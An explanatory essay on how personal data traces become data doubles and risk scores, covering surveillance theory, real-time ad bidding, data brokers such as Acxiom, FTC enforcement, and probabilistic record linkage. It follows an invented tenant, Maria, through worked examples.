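# Data doubles and data derivatives: how traces of personal data become machine-learning profiles, and the harm that follows

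## What data doubles and data derivatives are

A data double is the file that represents a person in an organisation's systems. Companies and public bodies compile it from traces, the records people leave when they buy something, carry a phone or look up a word. A data derivative is a score, flag or category computed from associations between such data and then passed on, often without the underlying data. The first term comes from surveillance studies and the second from writing on border security. Lenders, insurers, shops and governments use data doubles and data derivatives every day, but mostly call them by other names, such as "customer profile" and "risk score".

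Maria, an invented person, rents a flat and drives a connected car, which sends its location and her driving habits to the manufacturer. She does most of her shopping through a supermarket's app. Eight months ago, in the week she moved in, she missed a phone bill. A different organisation holds each of these facts, and none of them knows Maria personally. But a company that obtains data from each can assemble what looks like a description of her, and a stranger can then use it to decide whether she gets her next flat.

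### The double

*The surveillant assemblage* (Haggerty and Ericson, 2000) gives the standard definition of a data double. Surveillance systems first abstract human bodies from the places where they live and move, and separate them into discrete flows of data, such as Maria's driving, her groceries and her bill payments. Organisations then reassemble the flows, in a place Maria never visits, into a virtual "double" that they can scrutinise and single out for intervention. They don't have to check the double against Maria before using it.

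Haggerty and Ericson argued that systems that had once been separate were converging. They thought two older pictures of surveillance missed this, though both caught something real. One was George Orwell's Big Brother, a single state that watches everybody from the centre. The other was the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design that the philosopher Michel Foucault took as his model of modern discipline. Its cells face a central tower, and since the inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking, they learn to behave as if one always is. In Maria's case, the carmaker wanted to know about its cars and the supermarket about its stock. Joining their data put her under surveillance, though nobody had set out to watch her. Haggerty and Ericson called the joined-up whole an "assemblage", a term the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used for a collection of unlike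 things united only by the fact that they function together.

Ten years earlier, Deleuze (1990) had sketched what becomes of a person in such an arrangement in *Postscript on the Societies of Control*. The institutions Foucault studied, such as schools, barracks and factories, identified people by a signature, which marked out the individual, and a number, which gave their place in the mass. The newer "societies of control" use a code that works like a password, granting or refusing access. Individuals become "dividuals", divided into pieces that different systems handle separately. Deleuze borrowed Guattari's example of a city where residents carry an electronic card that raises the barrier to their own street, but may fail on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the computer tracking where everyone is matters more than the barrier. The essay is five pages long and argues more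 by image than by evidence, but its remark about a new kind of medicine fits later practice closely. Deleuze noticed that this medicine picks out "potential sick people and subjects at risk" before anything has happened to them.

### Records, accounts and twins

One company made a single record of Maria's missed phone bill. The record is either right or wrong, and Maria would recognise it if she saw it. A data double forms only when someone combines that record with others about her.

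*Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) sorts the models that institutions keep of people by who can create, edit and delete them. An identity record, such as a passport entry, belongs to one person permanently, and neither the holder nor the institution can change it alone. A user account is opened and edited by the person, and either side can close it. A user model is created by the institution, whose designers choose the characteristics they find relevant and fill them in by asking the user or analysing traces. They don't need explicit consent to do so. A social media platform therefore has one profile that the user edits and other people see, and another of the same user that the platform infers. Maria can correct her delivery address in the supermarket's app, but not a category such as "will switch shops for a discount", which she probably doesn't know exists.

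Slavkovik and colleagues use the term "digital voodoo doll" for a predictive model of one person that draws on data from several institutions at once. They class it as a special kind of data double. Deleting the model does little good while the data used to build it is still available. For example, someone who closes a Facebook account still visits websites that carry the company's tracking code, so a new profile starts to form. The person modelled has no direct way to edit the model, but the institution behind a particular version can change or delete that version, as they concede elsewhere. Their claim that no one can edit such a model therefore seems too strong.

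Engineers have a similar-sounding term, "digital twin", for a computer model of a particular engine or bridge that they keep in step with the real one through sensor readings, so that they can test changes on the model first. The twin is only worth having if it matches. Doubles carry no such requirement, and people can go on using one long after it has parted company with the facts. Tedeschi, Hautala and Resmini, whose own study of doubles comes from the Finnish city of Turku, cite the case of an expectant mother whose baby was never born but lived on in advertisers' data as a target for marketing. An engineer would call that a broken twin. (A language model that someone has asked to answer as a particular individual would is yet another thing, a simulated person.)

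### The derivative

The political geographer Louise Amoore borrowed "derivative" from finance, where it means a contract whose value depends on another asset and which traders can buy and sell without owning that asset. A data derivative can likewise be passed on without the data behind it. Maria's file records that she missed one bill and moved eight months ago. The derivative is an estimate of what she might do, such as fall behind with the rent. Anyone with access to the phone company's ledger can check whether she missed the bill, but the estimate concerns something that has not happened and rests mostly on what other people did. A letting agent may receive only a number, or the words "high risk", and never see the bill. Maria could dispute the bill with the phone company, but it is much less clear what she could say to dispute the number.

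A few invented tenants are enough to show how such a number is produced and to introduce the machine-learning terms involved.

| Tenant | Missed a bill in the past two years | Months at address when applying | Fell behind with rent within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 5 | yes |
| Ben | yes | 9 | yes |
| Chloe | yes | 10 | no |
| Dev | yes | 40 | no |
| Eva | no | 7 | no |
| Farid | no | 31 | yes |
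| Gita | no | 60 | no |
| Hugo | no | 24 | no |
| Maria | yes | 8 | not yet known |

The two middle columns are *features*, the inputs a model uses about each person. The last column is the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. *Training* means finding a pattern in the eight finished cases that connects the features to the label. Suppose a screening company uses a crude method. It groups tenants by whether they missed a bill and whether they had been at their address for less than a year, then calculates the share of each group that fell behind. Maria is in the same group as Ana, Ben and Chloe. Two of those three fell behind, so her *score* is 2/3, or about 0.67. The company flags everyone above a *threshold* of 0.5, so it flags Maria, but she would have passed on the same data if it had chosen 0.7.

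Chloe has the same features as Maria and would get the same flag, although she paid her rent. Farid's group scores 0.33, so the company would not flag him, although he fell behind. If Ben had kept up his payments, Maria's score would have dropped to 0.33 and she would have passed too, without doing anything differently. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly point out that a system that classifies someone as a woman because she clicks on what women typically click on may reclassify her when other women's habits change.

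A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for another characteristic. People who have recently arrived in a country tend to have short address histories, and so do people who have just left a violent partner. A model that penalises short stays at an address will penalise both groups, even though the table has no column for country of birth.

Real systems use far more features and fit weights to them instead of counting three rows, but the sequence is much the same. As Slavkovik and colleagues describe it, a model learns from many people's features, the operator runs it on one person's features, and the prediction then joins those features in the picture of that person. So the line between double and derivative is not clean in practice. Once the agent saves Maria's 0.67, it becomes another entry in her file, and the next company may well treat it as a fact about her.

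### Does the concept still fit?

In 2025 the journal *Surveillance & Society* ran a forum on the surveillant assemblage, with six essays and a closing reply by Haggerty. Part of the disagreement is about the body. The 2000 paper described the double as "pure virtuality". Abbey and Akbari (2025), in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, reply that the body always remains involved. They point to the iris scans of refugees who receive humanitarian aid, and to heart-rate monitors at borders. They also cite a British immigration appeal in which the judge accepted that the appellant had many links to British society. The judge still dismissed her case because she could keep in touch with friends and family over video chat, which made her virtual presence a reason to keep her physically out of the country.

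This criticism of the phrase "pure virtuality" is hard to answer, but it weakens the two-step definition much less, because the second step ends in an intervention. In the most important cases, that intervention physically affects a person, as when an officer turns someone back at a border.

Abbey and Akbari also object that the original account treats surveillance as if it fell on everyone alike. Haggerty and Ericson had held that the assemblage transforms the hierarchies of surveillance, since groups that once escaped routine monitoring now come under it. These points can both be true, since a wealthy driver's car may report on its owner while an asylum seeker goes through much deeper checks. But the critics seem right that the concept offers no way to express that difference in intensity. To know how unequal the burden is, one has to look at who gets flagged and what happens to them next.

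Abbey and Akbari's remaining complaint is about "desire", which in Deleuze and Guattari means roughly the force that holds an arrangement together. Haggerty and Ericson listed desires for control, governance, security, profit and entertainment. Abbey and Akbari want to add desires *against* surveillance, and to treat them as part of the system rather than as a protest from outside it. Some migrants, for example, choose an accent for the asylum interview, or cross a border zone at twilight to avoid infrared cameras. It matters to anyone who trains a model on such files that people deliberately supply some of the data in their doubles and keep other data out.

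*The Ontological Shift in Surveillance* (Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues, 2025) raises a different challenge, arguing that the technology has moved beyond what the concept of the data double can describe. Older systems represented people, it argues, while newer ones approximate them. Live facial recognition in policing, for example, estimates the probability of a resemblance without establishing who someone is. The shift is real, but it is less clear that it makes the concept obsolete. A likely match between a passer-by and a watchlist photograph is a derivative in the sense above, a computed guess that an officer acts on, and the watchlist entry behind it is still a file about a person. Slavkovik and colleagues had also already included prediction in the concept by treating their "voodoo doll" as one class of double.

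Haggerty's reply conceded that no model is fully comprehensive. To describe the larger trajectory, it proposed "surveillantization", which treats surveillance as an unfolding process. An earlier Danish article, *Den digitale dobbeltgænger* ("The Digital Double"), supports a more modest defence. It presents data doubles as products of networks, fragile and limited in scope, and borrows the word "oligopticon", Bruno Latour's name for a vantage point from which one sees very little but sees it well. On this reading, Maria has several partial doubles, each built for a purpose, but no total one, so it makes sense to find out what each contains and what people do with it. This version of the concept claims much less but survives most of the 2025 criticism.

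### How people experience their doubles

Most of this argument is made without asking the people concerned. The Turku study, *Data doubles co-constructing spatial practices* (Tedeschi, Hautala and Resmini, 2025), is an exception. It collected 31 diaries in autumn 2022 and in the autumn and winter of 2023. Each participant spent 14 days noting how smart devices, city spaces, feelings and rules interacted in daily life, then discussed the diary with the researchers. All but three participants belonged to Generation Z.

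Some entries are about access. In a situation like the one in Guattari's imaginary city, a student with the pseudonym Kelly found that her keycard would not open a new classroom and had to fetch a guard to update it. "I am inseparable from that keycard", she wrote. Other entries are about cameras. Sharon felt anxious after leaving a corner shop empty-handed because she thought she must have looked like she "stole something". She gets the same feeling when she searches her bag for her phone or wallet in a shop, and she is very conscious of how she moves there. David saw a live surveillance screen in a shopping mall and wondered how long the footage would be kept and whether anyone was behind the camera.

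These last two closely match the panopticon, in which people watch themselves because they cannot tell whether anyone else is watching. The assemblage adds to Foucault's account without replacing it.

Sharon also shares her location with close friends, mostly for safety, and gets jealous when the map shows them together without her. She knows that the map is not always accurate and that she has misread it many times, but it still affects her mood so much that she has thought of switching it off. The same thing happens on a larger scale with credit files and watchlists. A data double can be wrong and still have an effect, even when the person using it knows that it is sometimes wrong.

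Tedeschi and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that participants experience doubles as active beings which shape movement and behaviour together with them. The diaries support part of this, since they show that people change what they do because of records, or the thought of records. They don't show whether participants would have described the records as beings with agency unprompted, because the guiding questions asked what their data doubles were "doing" and whether the doubles influenced them. The researchers acknowledge that these prompts may have shaped the answers, and that a largely university-linked group in one medium-sized Finnish city cannot represent an urban population. A diary is also limited to what its writer notices, and Kelly noticed the keycard because it failed in front of her. If a letting agent had turned her down over a score like Maria's, she might have written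 only that she did not get the flat.

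## How personal traces are collected and sold

Maria knows that her carmaker, supermarket and phone company keep records about her. She is less likely to know about the companies that get data from her phone, because she has never dealt with most of them. Some are *data brokers*, which compile and sell data on people they mostly don't deal with directly. Others sell advertising and pass data on as part of that business.

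### Where the traces come from

Suppose Maria installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. The code that shows ads in the app probably came from an advertising company as a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package that runs inside the app and can use the permissions she gave the app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital rights group, reported that some of these kits automatically feed users' location into systems that location brokers use to track people. Cohen and Budington (2026), in *Developers*, identified several kits whose makers publicly acknowledge that they collect and share location by default in any app with permission to use it. A developer who never looks at the settings can therefore expose users without meaning to. The companies' own statements leave little doubt about the default, but they don't show how many developers switched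 it off.

Websites contain similar code, known as trackers, which report a visit to outside companies. FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million to settle claims by California's privacy agency that it had shared visitors' personal information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. Some of the data that outside companies receive is intimate. A jury found against Meta in a class action over data from Flo, an app for tracking menstrual cycles, according to Consumer Reports.

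The phone network can also expose a phone's location, because it must track roughly where the phone is to connect a call. AT&T and Verizon sold access to this information, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to back the communications regulator's attempt to fine them, Techdirt reported. Location data is also easy to obtain. A US broker gave reporters at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* a free sample covering two weeks of 2025. One of them used it to find out where a colleague had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

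Connected cars record where and how people drive. Ford and General Motors made headlines in 2024 for secretly sharing data on driving behaviour, according to Consumer Reports, and some of this data reached insurers. Smart televisions have their own tracking identifier. Brokers can hold it alongside a phone's advertising ID, a home's internet address and a car's vehicle identification number, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026).

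Loyalty cards link purchases to a named shopper. When Maria uses the supermarket's app, the supermarket gets a history of what she buys. When a shopper pays cash without a card, it gets only a record of the sale. Consumer Reports (2026) cites its earlier investigation of the "secret shopper profiles" kept by the US supermarket chain Kroger.

Data brokers can also collect personal data from public records, even if a person uses no app or card. When members of Congress asked the broker Acxiom to list its sources, the company refused, citing trade secrets, but described them in general terms. According to an older account by the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, they included property assessments, vehicle and driving licence records, hunting licences, voter records, and court records of bankruptcies and criminal convictions. Acxiom also used information that people had given in consumer surveys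 and product registration forms.

Conversations with chatbots are the least documented channel. If Maria asks a chatbot what to do about a missed phone bill, the company running it receives the question in full sentences, perhaps with the reason she missed it. A privacy advocate's report in May 2026 named OpenAI among more than thirty digital companies that make it difficult for users to control their data, according to the Bloomberg Law story *Uber, Meta Hinder Users' Ability to Control Data, Study Says*. That finding doesn't show that anyone sells the conversations. There is better evidence that personal data is sold to AI companies. Brokers registered in California disclosed selling personal information to generative AI firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

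In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they made false claims about a marketing service called "Active Listening". The service had seemed to confirm a common suspicion that phones listen to people for advertisers, but the case is evidence that the firms boasted about surveillance they could not deliver.

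### One auction, step by step

When Maria opens the weather app, the ad space on her screen is auctioned in a fraction of a second, which the industry calls *real-time bidding*. *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of platform. Supply-side platforms work for websites and apps, demand-side platforms work for advertisers, and ad exchanges connect the two. Large companies often work for both sides.

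The trade publication PPC Land describes how an auction runs under OpenRTB, the industry's technical standard. In Maria's case it would go roughly like this:

1. The app contacts the developer's ad server, or a program that offers the space to several exchanges.
2. An exchange or supply-side platform writes a *bid request*. This message describes the ad space, the app, the phone and whatever the seller knows about Maria. The exchange sends it to every connected demand-side platform.
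3. Each platform decides what Maria's attention is worth, often with the help of a profile it already has. It must answer within a time limit, which is 120 milliseconds in the standard's own example. It returns a price and an ad, or an empty reply.
4. The exchange picks a winner and tells it the price. Maria sees an ad for raincoats.

Every bidder has now received the request, and nothing in the sequence takes it back from the losers. It can hold a good deal:

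| Part of the request | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Site or app | Page address or app identifier, and the page the person came from |
| Device | Internet (IP) address, make, model, phone carrier, advertising ID, and whether the user has limited ad tracking |
| Location | Latitude and longitude, whether they came from GPS, the IP address or the user, accuracy in metres, and age in seconds |
| User | The exchange's ID for the person, the buyer's own ID, IDs from other companies, interest categories and a record of consent |
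| Legal flags | Signals that European privacy law or US children's privacy law applies |
| Source | A transaction number and a list of paid intermediaries |

OpenRTB requires only two elements in a request, an identifier for the auction and a description of the ad space, and neither contains information about Maria. But exchanges can ask for more. According to The MediaGrid's *Device Object*, the documentation of one exchange, the exchange requires an IP address in almost every request and discards requests with invalid ones. If the user has opted out under European or Californian law, the exchange removes the IP address and the advertising ID. EFF points out that requests with more personal data attract higher bids, which gives sellers a reason to fill in the optional fields. The standard has become slightly stricter over time, and its 2022 version discouraged sending year of birth and gender.

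Estimates of how many companies receive a request vary widely. EFF says thousands, while *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives dozens and sometimes hundreds per transaction. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) counted 4,698 companies that Google allowed to receive data about people in the US. These figures probably measure different things. A company may have permission to receive Google's requests without being connected to a particular auction, and one demand-side platform can bid for many advertisers. For a single ad in Maria's weather app, the lower range seems the safer guess.

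A losing bidder's contract largely determines what it may do with the request. Google's rules for one of its buying programmes forbid losing bidders from building profiles from the data or combining it with data from elsewhere, and limit storage to 18 months. But Google cannot see inside a bidder's servers. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2019 that relying on contracts to control onward sharing did not seem appropriate. Some companies sell the data openly. The location-data company Unacast tells prospective customers in *Real-Time Location Data* that the auction stream is the only supply of location data that arrives the moment a device produces it.

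### How much data goes out

The best-known figures for the volume come from ICCL's *Note on scale of Real-Time Bidding data broadcasts* (2022) and the estimate published with it, which put the total at 178 trillion broadcasts a year across the US and Europe, and at 747 a day for each US user. These broadcasts are messages about people, and they far outnumber the ads people see. A more recent complaint to the FTC, EPIC and ICCL Enforce's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025), concerns Google alone. PPC Land reports that the complaint puts Google's system at about 31 billion broadcasts a day about people in the US. According to EPIC's *Google and CEO Sundar Pichai Under Fire for Sending Americans’ Data* (2025), the system operates on 33.7 million websites, 92% of Android apps and 77% of iPhone apps.

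These estimates are hard to reconcile. Google's 31 billion comes to about 90 a day for each US resident, far below 747, although EFF says that Google handles most auctions. The 2022 note put California alone at 35 billion a day, more than the later complaint attributes to Google in the whole country. Double counting may explain part of the gap, since sellers often offer the same ad space through several exchanges. The 2022 figures are based on industry data from a source that ICCL did not name, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Companies almost certainly send tens of billions of these messages a day about people in the US. The higher totals are plausible but much less certain.

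The analytics firm DataBeat found that only 0.183% of bid requests in May 2026 led to an ad, or about one in 550. One Roku television device generated 1.7 million requests in one day, according to an executive at The Trade Desk, a large demand-side platform. Nobody watches that many ads, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much a company learns about a person. A few hundred requests with accurate locations would reveal more about Maria than a million identical ones from her living room.

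### The brokers and the Acxiom files

The Independent, citing the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, reported that the US has at least 750 data brokers. Some run "people search" websites where almost anyone can look up a neighbour for a small fee. Others, including Acxiom and Epsilon, sell only to organisations. California's register listed more than 500 brokers in March 2026, and about 110 of them said they collected precise location, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). The list included companies better known for other business, such as the carmaker General Motors and the phone company T-Mobile.

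The register of data brokers doesn't show what a broker holds about any one person. To find out, Consumer Reports asked volunteers to request their own files, which new privacy laws in a handful of states allow. Hundreds responded. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), published in September with Consumer Reports, describes the files they received. More than 100 had arrived by then, and Consumer Reports shared them with The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and its partner CalMatters. The reporters focused on Acxiom because it is large and gave people detailed answers.

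Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit in Oregon, received a 58-page file. It purported to list her income, employment, education, online shopping, charitable donations, and the latitude and longitude of her home. It also named dozens of companies to which Acxiom had sold data or inferences about her. She said much of the information was wrong.

The reporters found predictions in more than 3,000 categories across the files. Acxiom estimated people's "alcohol usage", their body mass index, the ages and genders of their children, and how likely they were to get a mammogram or to not have enough food. It also scored them from 1 to 100 on whether they were looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck. Most of these predictions are data derivatives.

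The most unusual part of the Acxiom files was the list of more than 100 buyers. Laws in Minnesota, Oregon and other states require companies to disclose where they sell personal data. The buyers included the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, Janssen Pharmaceuticals, and General Motors, which also sells personal data. Consumer Reports disclosed that its own membership arm uses information derived from brokers, including Acxiom, to estimate who might become a member.

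Reed's file wasn't the only one with errors. One broker's report contained six different guesses at the same person's age. A marketer may not mind, since a badly aimed leaflet costs very little. An error matters more if someone uses the same file to decide whether to insure a person, but the investigation doesn't show how often that happens.

The files are strong evidence of what Acxiom holds on these volunteers and to whom it sells, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because people who request their files may differ from those who don't, and the project covered only a few brokers. Acxiom claims to have profiles of roughly 95% of US adults, but that claim is also advertising. Nobody checked every entry for accuracy, so the error rate is unknown. The list of buyers doesn't prove what each company did with the data. GEICO, for example, might have used it to post leaflets, to set prices,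 or for something else.

### What regulators have stopped

The FTC has acted against several companies that sold sensitive location data, which reveals visits to places such as clinics and churches. Piedmont Exedra's *Who’s selling your digital data?* reported that Outlogic settled in January 2024 and agreed to stop selling such data, but insisted that the FTC had found "no misuse of any data".

In December 2024 the FTC announced its first case over data from ad auctions, against the broker Mobilewalla. The agency alleged that between January 2018 and June 2020 Mobilewalla gathered more than 500 million advertising IDs paired with precise locations, and that it kept data even from auctions it had lost. According to EFF, customers used Mobilewalla's data to track union organisers and people at Black Lives Matter protests. Mobilewalla also sold auction data to another broker, Gravy Analytics,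 whose subsidiary Venntel supplied US government agencies. The final order of January 2025 bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data except to take part in the auctions. That month the FTC also finalised an order restricting Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling sensitive location data.

FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented in the Mobilewalla case, arguing that a breach of contract between businesses is not automatically an unfair practice. Her objection matters for other brokers too, because if the wrong lies in breaking an exchange's rules, a broker whose contract lets it keep the data has done nothing wrong, even though Maria is no better off.

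These orders bind only the companies they name, and the trade has continued. The Belgian reporters' free sample covered part of 2025, and the 110 California brokers disclosed in 2026 that they collect location data. California's penalties can be small. The state fined the broker Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register on time and barred it from selling Californians' data, after the company had traded in information on millions of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, according to PhoneArena's *Millions of users’ personal data was traded behind the scenes*.

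A private lawsuit has slightly changed the auctions. Under a settlement that a US court approved in March 2026, Google must offer a setting that removes advertising IDs, IP addresses and some other identifiers from bid requests. Users have to switch it on, and it works only if they are signed in to a Google account or their browser accepts third-party cookies, which are small files that let outside companies recognise a browser across websites.

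### The case for the trade

The industry defends the trade by saying that personal data pays for free services. If requests with more personal data attract higher bids, as EFF itself says, then Maria's weather app would probably earn less without her data. EFF wants advertisers to choose ads by the content of the page instead, such as an ad for raincoats beside a forecast of rain. Apps could still sell ads this way, but EFF doesn't estimate how much money developers would lose, and the loss could be serious for a small app.

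But the argument covers much less of the trade than it seems to. Maria paid for her car and groceries, and she pays for her phone service. Public records don't fund free apps either. Even within advertising, a company that collects data from ad auctions without placing ads, as the FTC accused Mobilewalla of doing, pays the app developer nothing for the data.

Fraud prevention is a better argument. A bank that has never met an applicant needs to check that the name, address and date of birth belong together, and a broker's file can help. Caserta (2015), testifying for Acxiom before a US Senate committee, listed fraud management, telephone directories and marketing as the company's three categories of information product. Together they made up less than 20% of its business. The testimony is old, but it shows that Acxiom itself treated fraud checks and marketing as separate products, and a bank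 doesn't need to know how much an applicant drinks to check an address.

Brokers' files can also help criminals. Minority members of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee investigated the industry and estimated that breaches at brokers had cost consumers $20 billion through identity theft (Joint Economic Committee Minority, 2026, as reported in The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions*, 2026). The estimate doesn't subtract the fraud that brokers' checks prevented, so it doesn't show whether the trade does more harm than good. It does weaken the claim that sharing more data more widely makes people safer. Banks' need for these checks would justify a small, well-guarded file for that purpose, but not the sale of 3,000 predictions to anyone in marketing.

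### Maria's traces

By the time Maria applies for her next flat, she has left at least these traces:

| Trace | Who holds it | Where it may go next |
|---|---|---|
| The missed bill | Phone company | Credit reference companies |
| Her phone's rough position | Phone company | Buyers of location data, if the company sells access |
| Routes and driving habits | Carmaker | Brokers and insurers |
| Grocery purchases | Supermarket | Advertisers and brokers |
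| Precise location and advertising ID | Weather app's developer and its advertising partners | Bidders in the auction, some of which may resell it |
| Web pages she visited | The websites and the companies behind their trackers | Advertisers and brokers |
| Her vehicle registration | Government agency | Brokers, where the law allows |
| Her question about the missed bill | Chatbot company | Unclear |

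The phone company identifies her by a name and an account number, the carmaker by a vehicle number, and the bidders by an advertising ID that she can reset. Some of these records still list her old address.

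## How scattered records are joined to one person

A company that screens tenants wants one file on Maria, but the records it can get identify people in different ways. *Record linkage* means deciding which records belong to the same person. A missed link leaves part of Maria's history out of her file, and a false link adds part of someone else's. Stricter matching rules produce fewer false links but more missed ones, so whoever joins the records must decide which mistake is worse.

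### Exact matching

Maria gave the same email address to the supermarket and the carmaker. If the two companies compare their customer lists, they can use that address to link her grocery purchases to her driving data. Phone numbers and advertising IDs work the same way. *Identity and Identifier Terms and Concepts*, published by LiveRamp, a US company that links records for marketers, lists all three as accepted inputs.

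Companies often *hash* an address before they share it, which means they put it through a formula that returns a meaningless-looking string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can simply run the formula backwards. The supermarket and the carmaker can therefore join Maria's records by swapping lists of strings and looking for matches, without either sending her address.

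Companies often claim that hashed data is anonymous. FTC staff rejected this claim in 2024 because the hash of an email address never changes, so it still identifies one person wherever she uses that address. Hashes are also often easy to reverse. To recover a phone number, someone can hash every possible number until one matches, and a computer can do the same for US social security numbers in seconds. Nobody has a complete list of email addresses, but marketing companies have collected a great many that can be hashed and compared in the same way. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan reported some years ago in *Four cents to deanonymize* that a firm called Datafinder charged four cents for each address it recovered.

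The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online mental health counselling service, sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of its visitors and users, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. According to the complaint, Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target ads at them.

A company could mix a secret value into each address before hashing it, which would stop outsiders from working out the address by guessing. But a partner without the secret couldn't match the hashes to its own records, and matching is usually why marketers share them.

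### The identity graph

Exact matching fails when two records have no identifier in common. The bidders in the weather app's auction have the advertising ID of Maria's phone, while the supermarket has her email address. If she signs in to a shopping app on that phone, the app's owner may see both together. An *identity graph* is a database that stores such links. A company can use it to get from Maria's grocery account to her email address, then to her phone, and then to the places where the weather app located her.

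LiveRamp's graph has separate IDs for people, for places, and for households, which the company defines as adults who live and move together. LiveRamp links browsers, phones and televisions to these IDs. It gives a device a temporary ID if it doesn't yet know whose it is, and can replace that ID once it finds out.

*Pervasive identity surveillance for marketing purposes* (Christl and Toner, 2024) found that the graph covered 700 million people, including 45 million in the UK and 25 million in France. A client typically sends LiveRamp its customer records and gets back a code in place of each person's name. Different clients get different codes for Maria, but LiveRamp can translate between them. The company says its codes pass through advertising auctions 60 billion times a day.

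Christl and Toner concluded that such a code joins data across companies more effectively than a name would. That seems right, since many people may share Maria's name, and she could change it. But they relied largely on LiveRamp's own documentation and marketing, which are better evidence of what clients can do with the codes than of what clients actually do.

Identity graphs also contain mistakes. When someone moves house or changes phones, LiveRamp's systems may create a new identity record, so Maria may have several. LiveRamp also warns clients that a single customer record can combine one person's name and email address with another person's household and phone. The company merges records only when it is highly confident that they belong to the same person, and its confidence grows each time it sees the same two identifiers together. This repetition is reasonable evidence, but the identifiers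 of a couple who share a shopping account will also appear together repeatedly.

### When records only partly agree

LiveRamp's *The Ultimate Guide to Identity Resolution* recommends adding probabilistic matching, which accepts links that are likely but not certain. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the classic method in 1969, and it was still widely used decades later, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016).

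The method gives each field, such as surname or postcode, two probabilities: *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. *m* is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1−m)/(1−u). Since adding is easier than multiplying, programs can use logarithms. Agreement then adds a weight of log₂(m/u) and disagreement adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), so a weight of +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them.

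Suppose the screening company searches a file of 50 million people for Maria. It finds a missed phone bill under her surname and date of birth, but with a different postcode from the one on her application. With invented figures, the evidence looks like this:

| Field | Result | m | u | Multiplies the odds by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.89 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | +14.57 |
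| Postcode | disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.2 | −2.32 |
| All three | | | | about 4.6 million | +22.14 |

If the file contains one record for each person, the odds that any particular record is Maria's start at about 1 to 50 million. Multiplying those odds by the factor of 4.6 million gives about 0.09 to 1, so even a match this strong is right only about 8% of the time.

In a file of 50 million people, about two strangers will share Maria's surname and date of birth (50 million × 0.001 × 0.00004 = 2), and they will almost certainly have different postcodes. Maria's own record would match on surname and date of birth but not postcode only about 18% of the time, because it usually has the right postcode. A record that matches in this way is therefore about 11 times more likely to belong to a stranger than to Maria.

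The probability is low mainly because Maria moved. If the postcodes had agreed, that field would have multiplied the odds by 800 instead of 0.2, and the match would have been right more than 99% of the time. If the company knew she had moved, it could treat the different postcode as almost no evidence either way. The probability would then rise to about 32%, or roughly one in three, because Maria and the two strangers would be equally good candidates. To do better, the company would need another detail, such as her previous address.

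The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of m and u. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) describes how to estimate them by counting how often each field agrees among pairs already known to match or not to match, for example in an earlier linked file. Mistakes in that file can carry over into the estimates. Both figures are also averages, so an m of 0.8 for postcodes may be right for the population as a whole but far too high for young renters, who move often.

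*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that Fellegi and Sunter's methods for estimating m and u also assume that fields agree independently, both among pairs of records that belong to the same person and among pairs that don't. Twins who live together break this assumption, because being twins in one household gives them the same surname, birth date and postcode.

The method uses two thresholds. It treats pairs above the upper one as matches, pairs below the lower one as non-matches, and the rest as undecided. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for whatever error rates the user chooses to tolerate, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. A person can then check those pairs, but a company that skips this step to save money has to guess, and Maria's 8% match could end up in her file.

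### Putting names to nameless data

Organisations often remove names before they publish or sell data, but the remaining details can still identify people, as Maria's birth date and postcode do. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount two classic results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postal code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of the US population. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time could single out 95% of people in mobile phone data.

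To name someone whose record is unique in a dataset, an attacker needs a second source that contains both the name and some of the same details. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used public profiles on the film site IMDb, which they matched to film ratings that Netflix had published without names. A data holder might reply that its file covers only part of the population, so an apparent match could be somebody else. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues answered this objection with a statistical model that estimates how likely such a match is to be correct.

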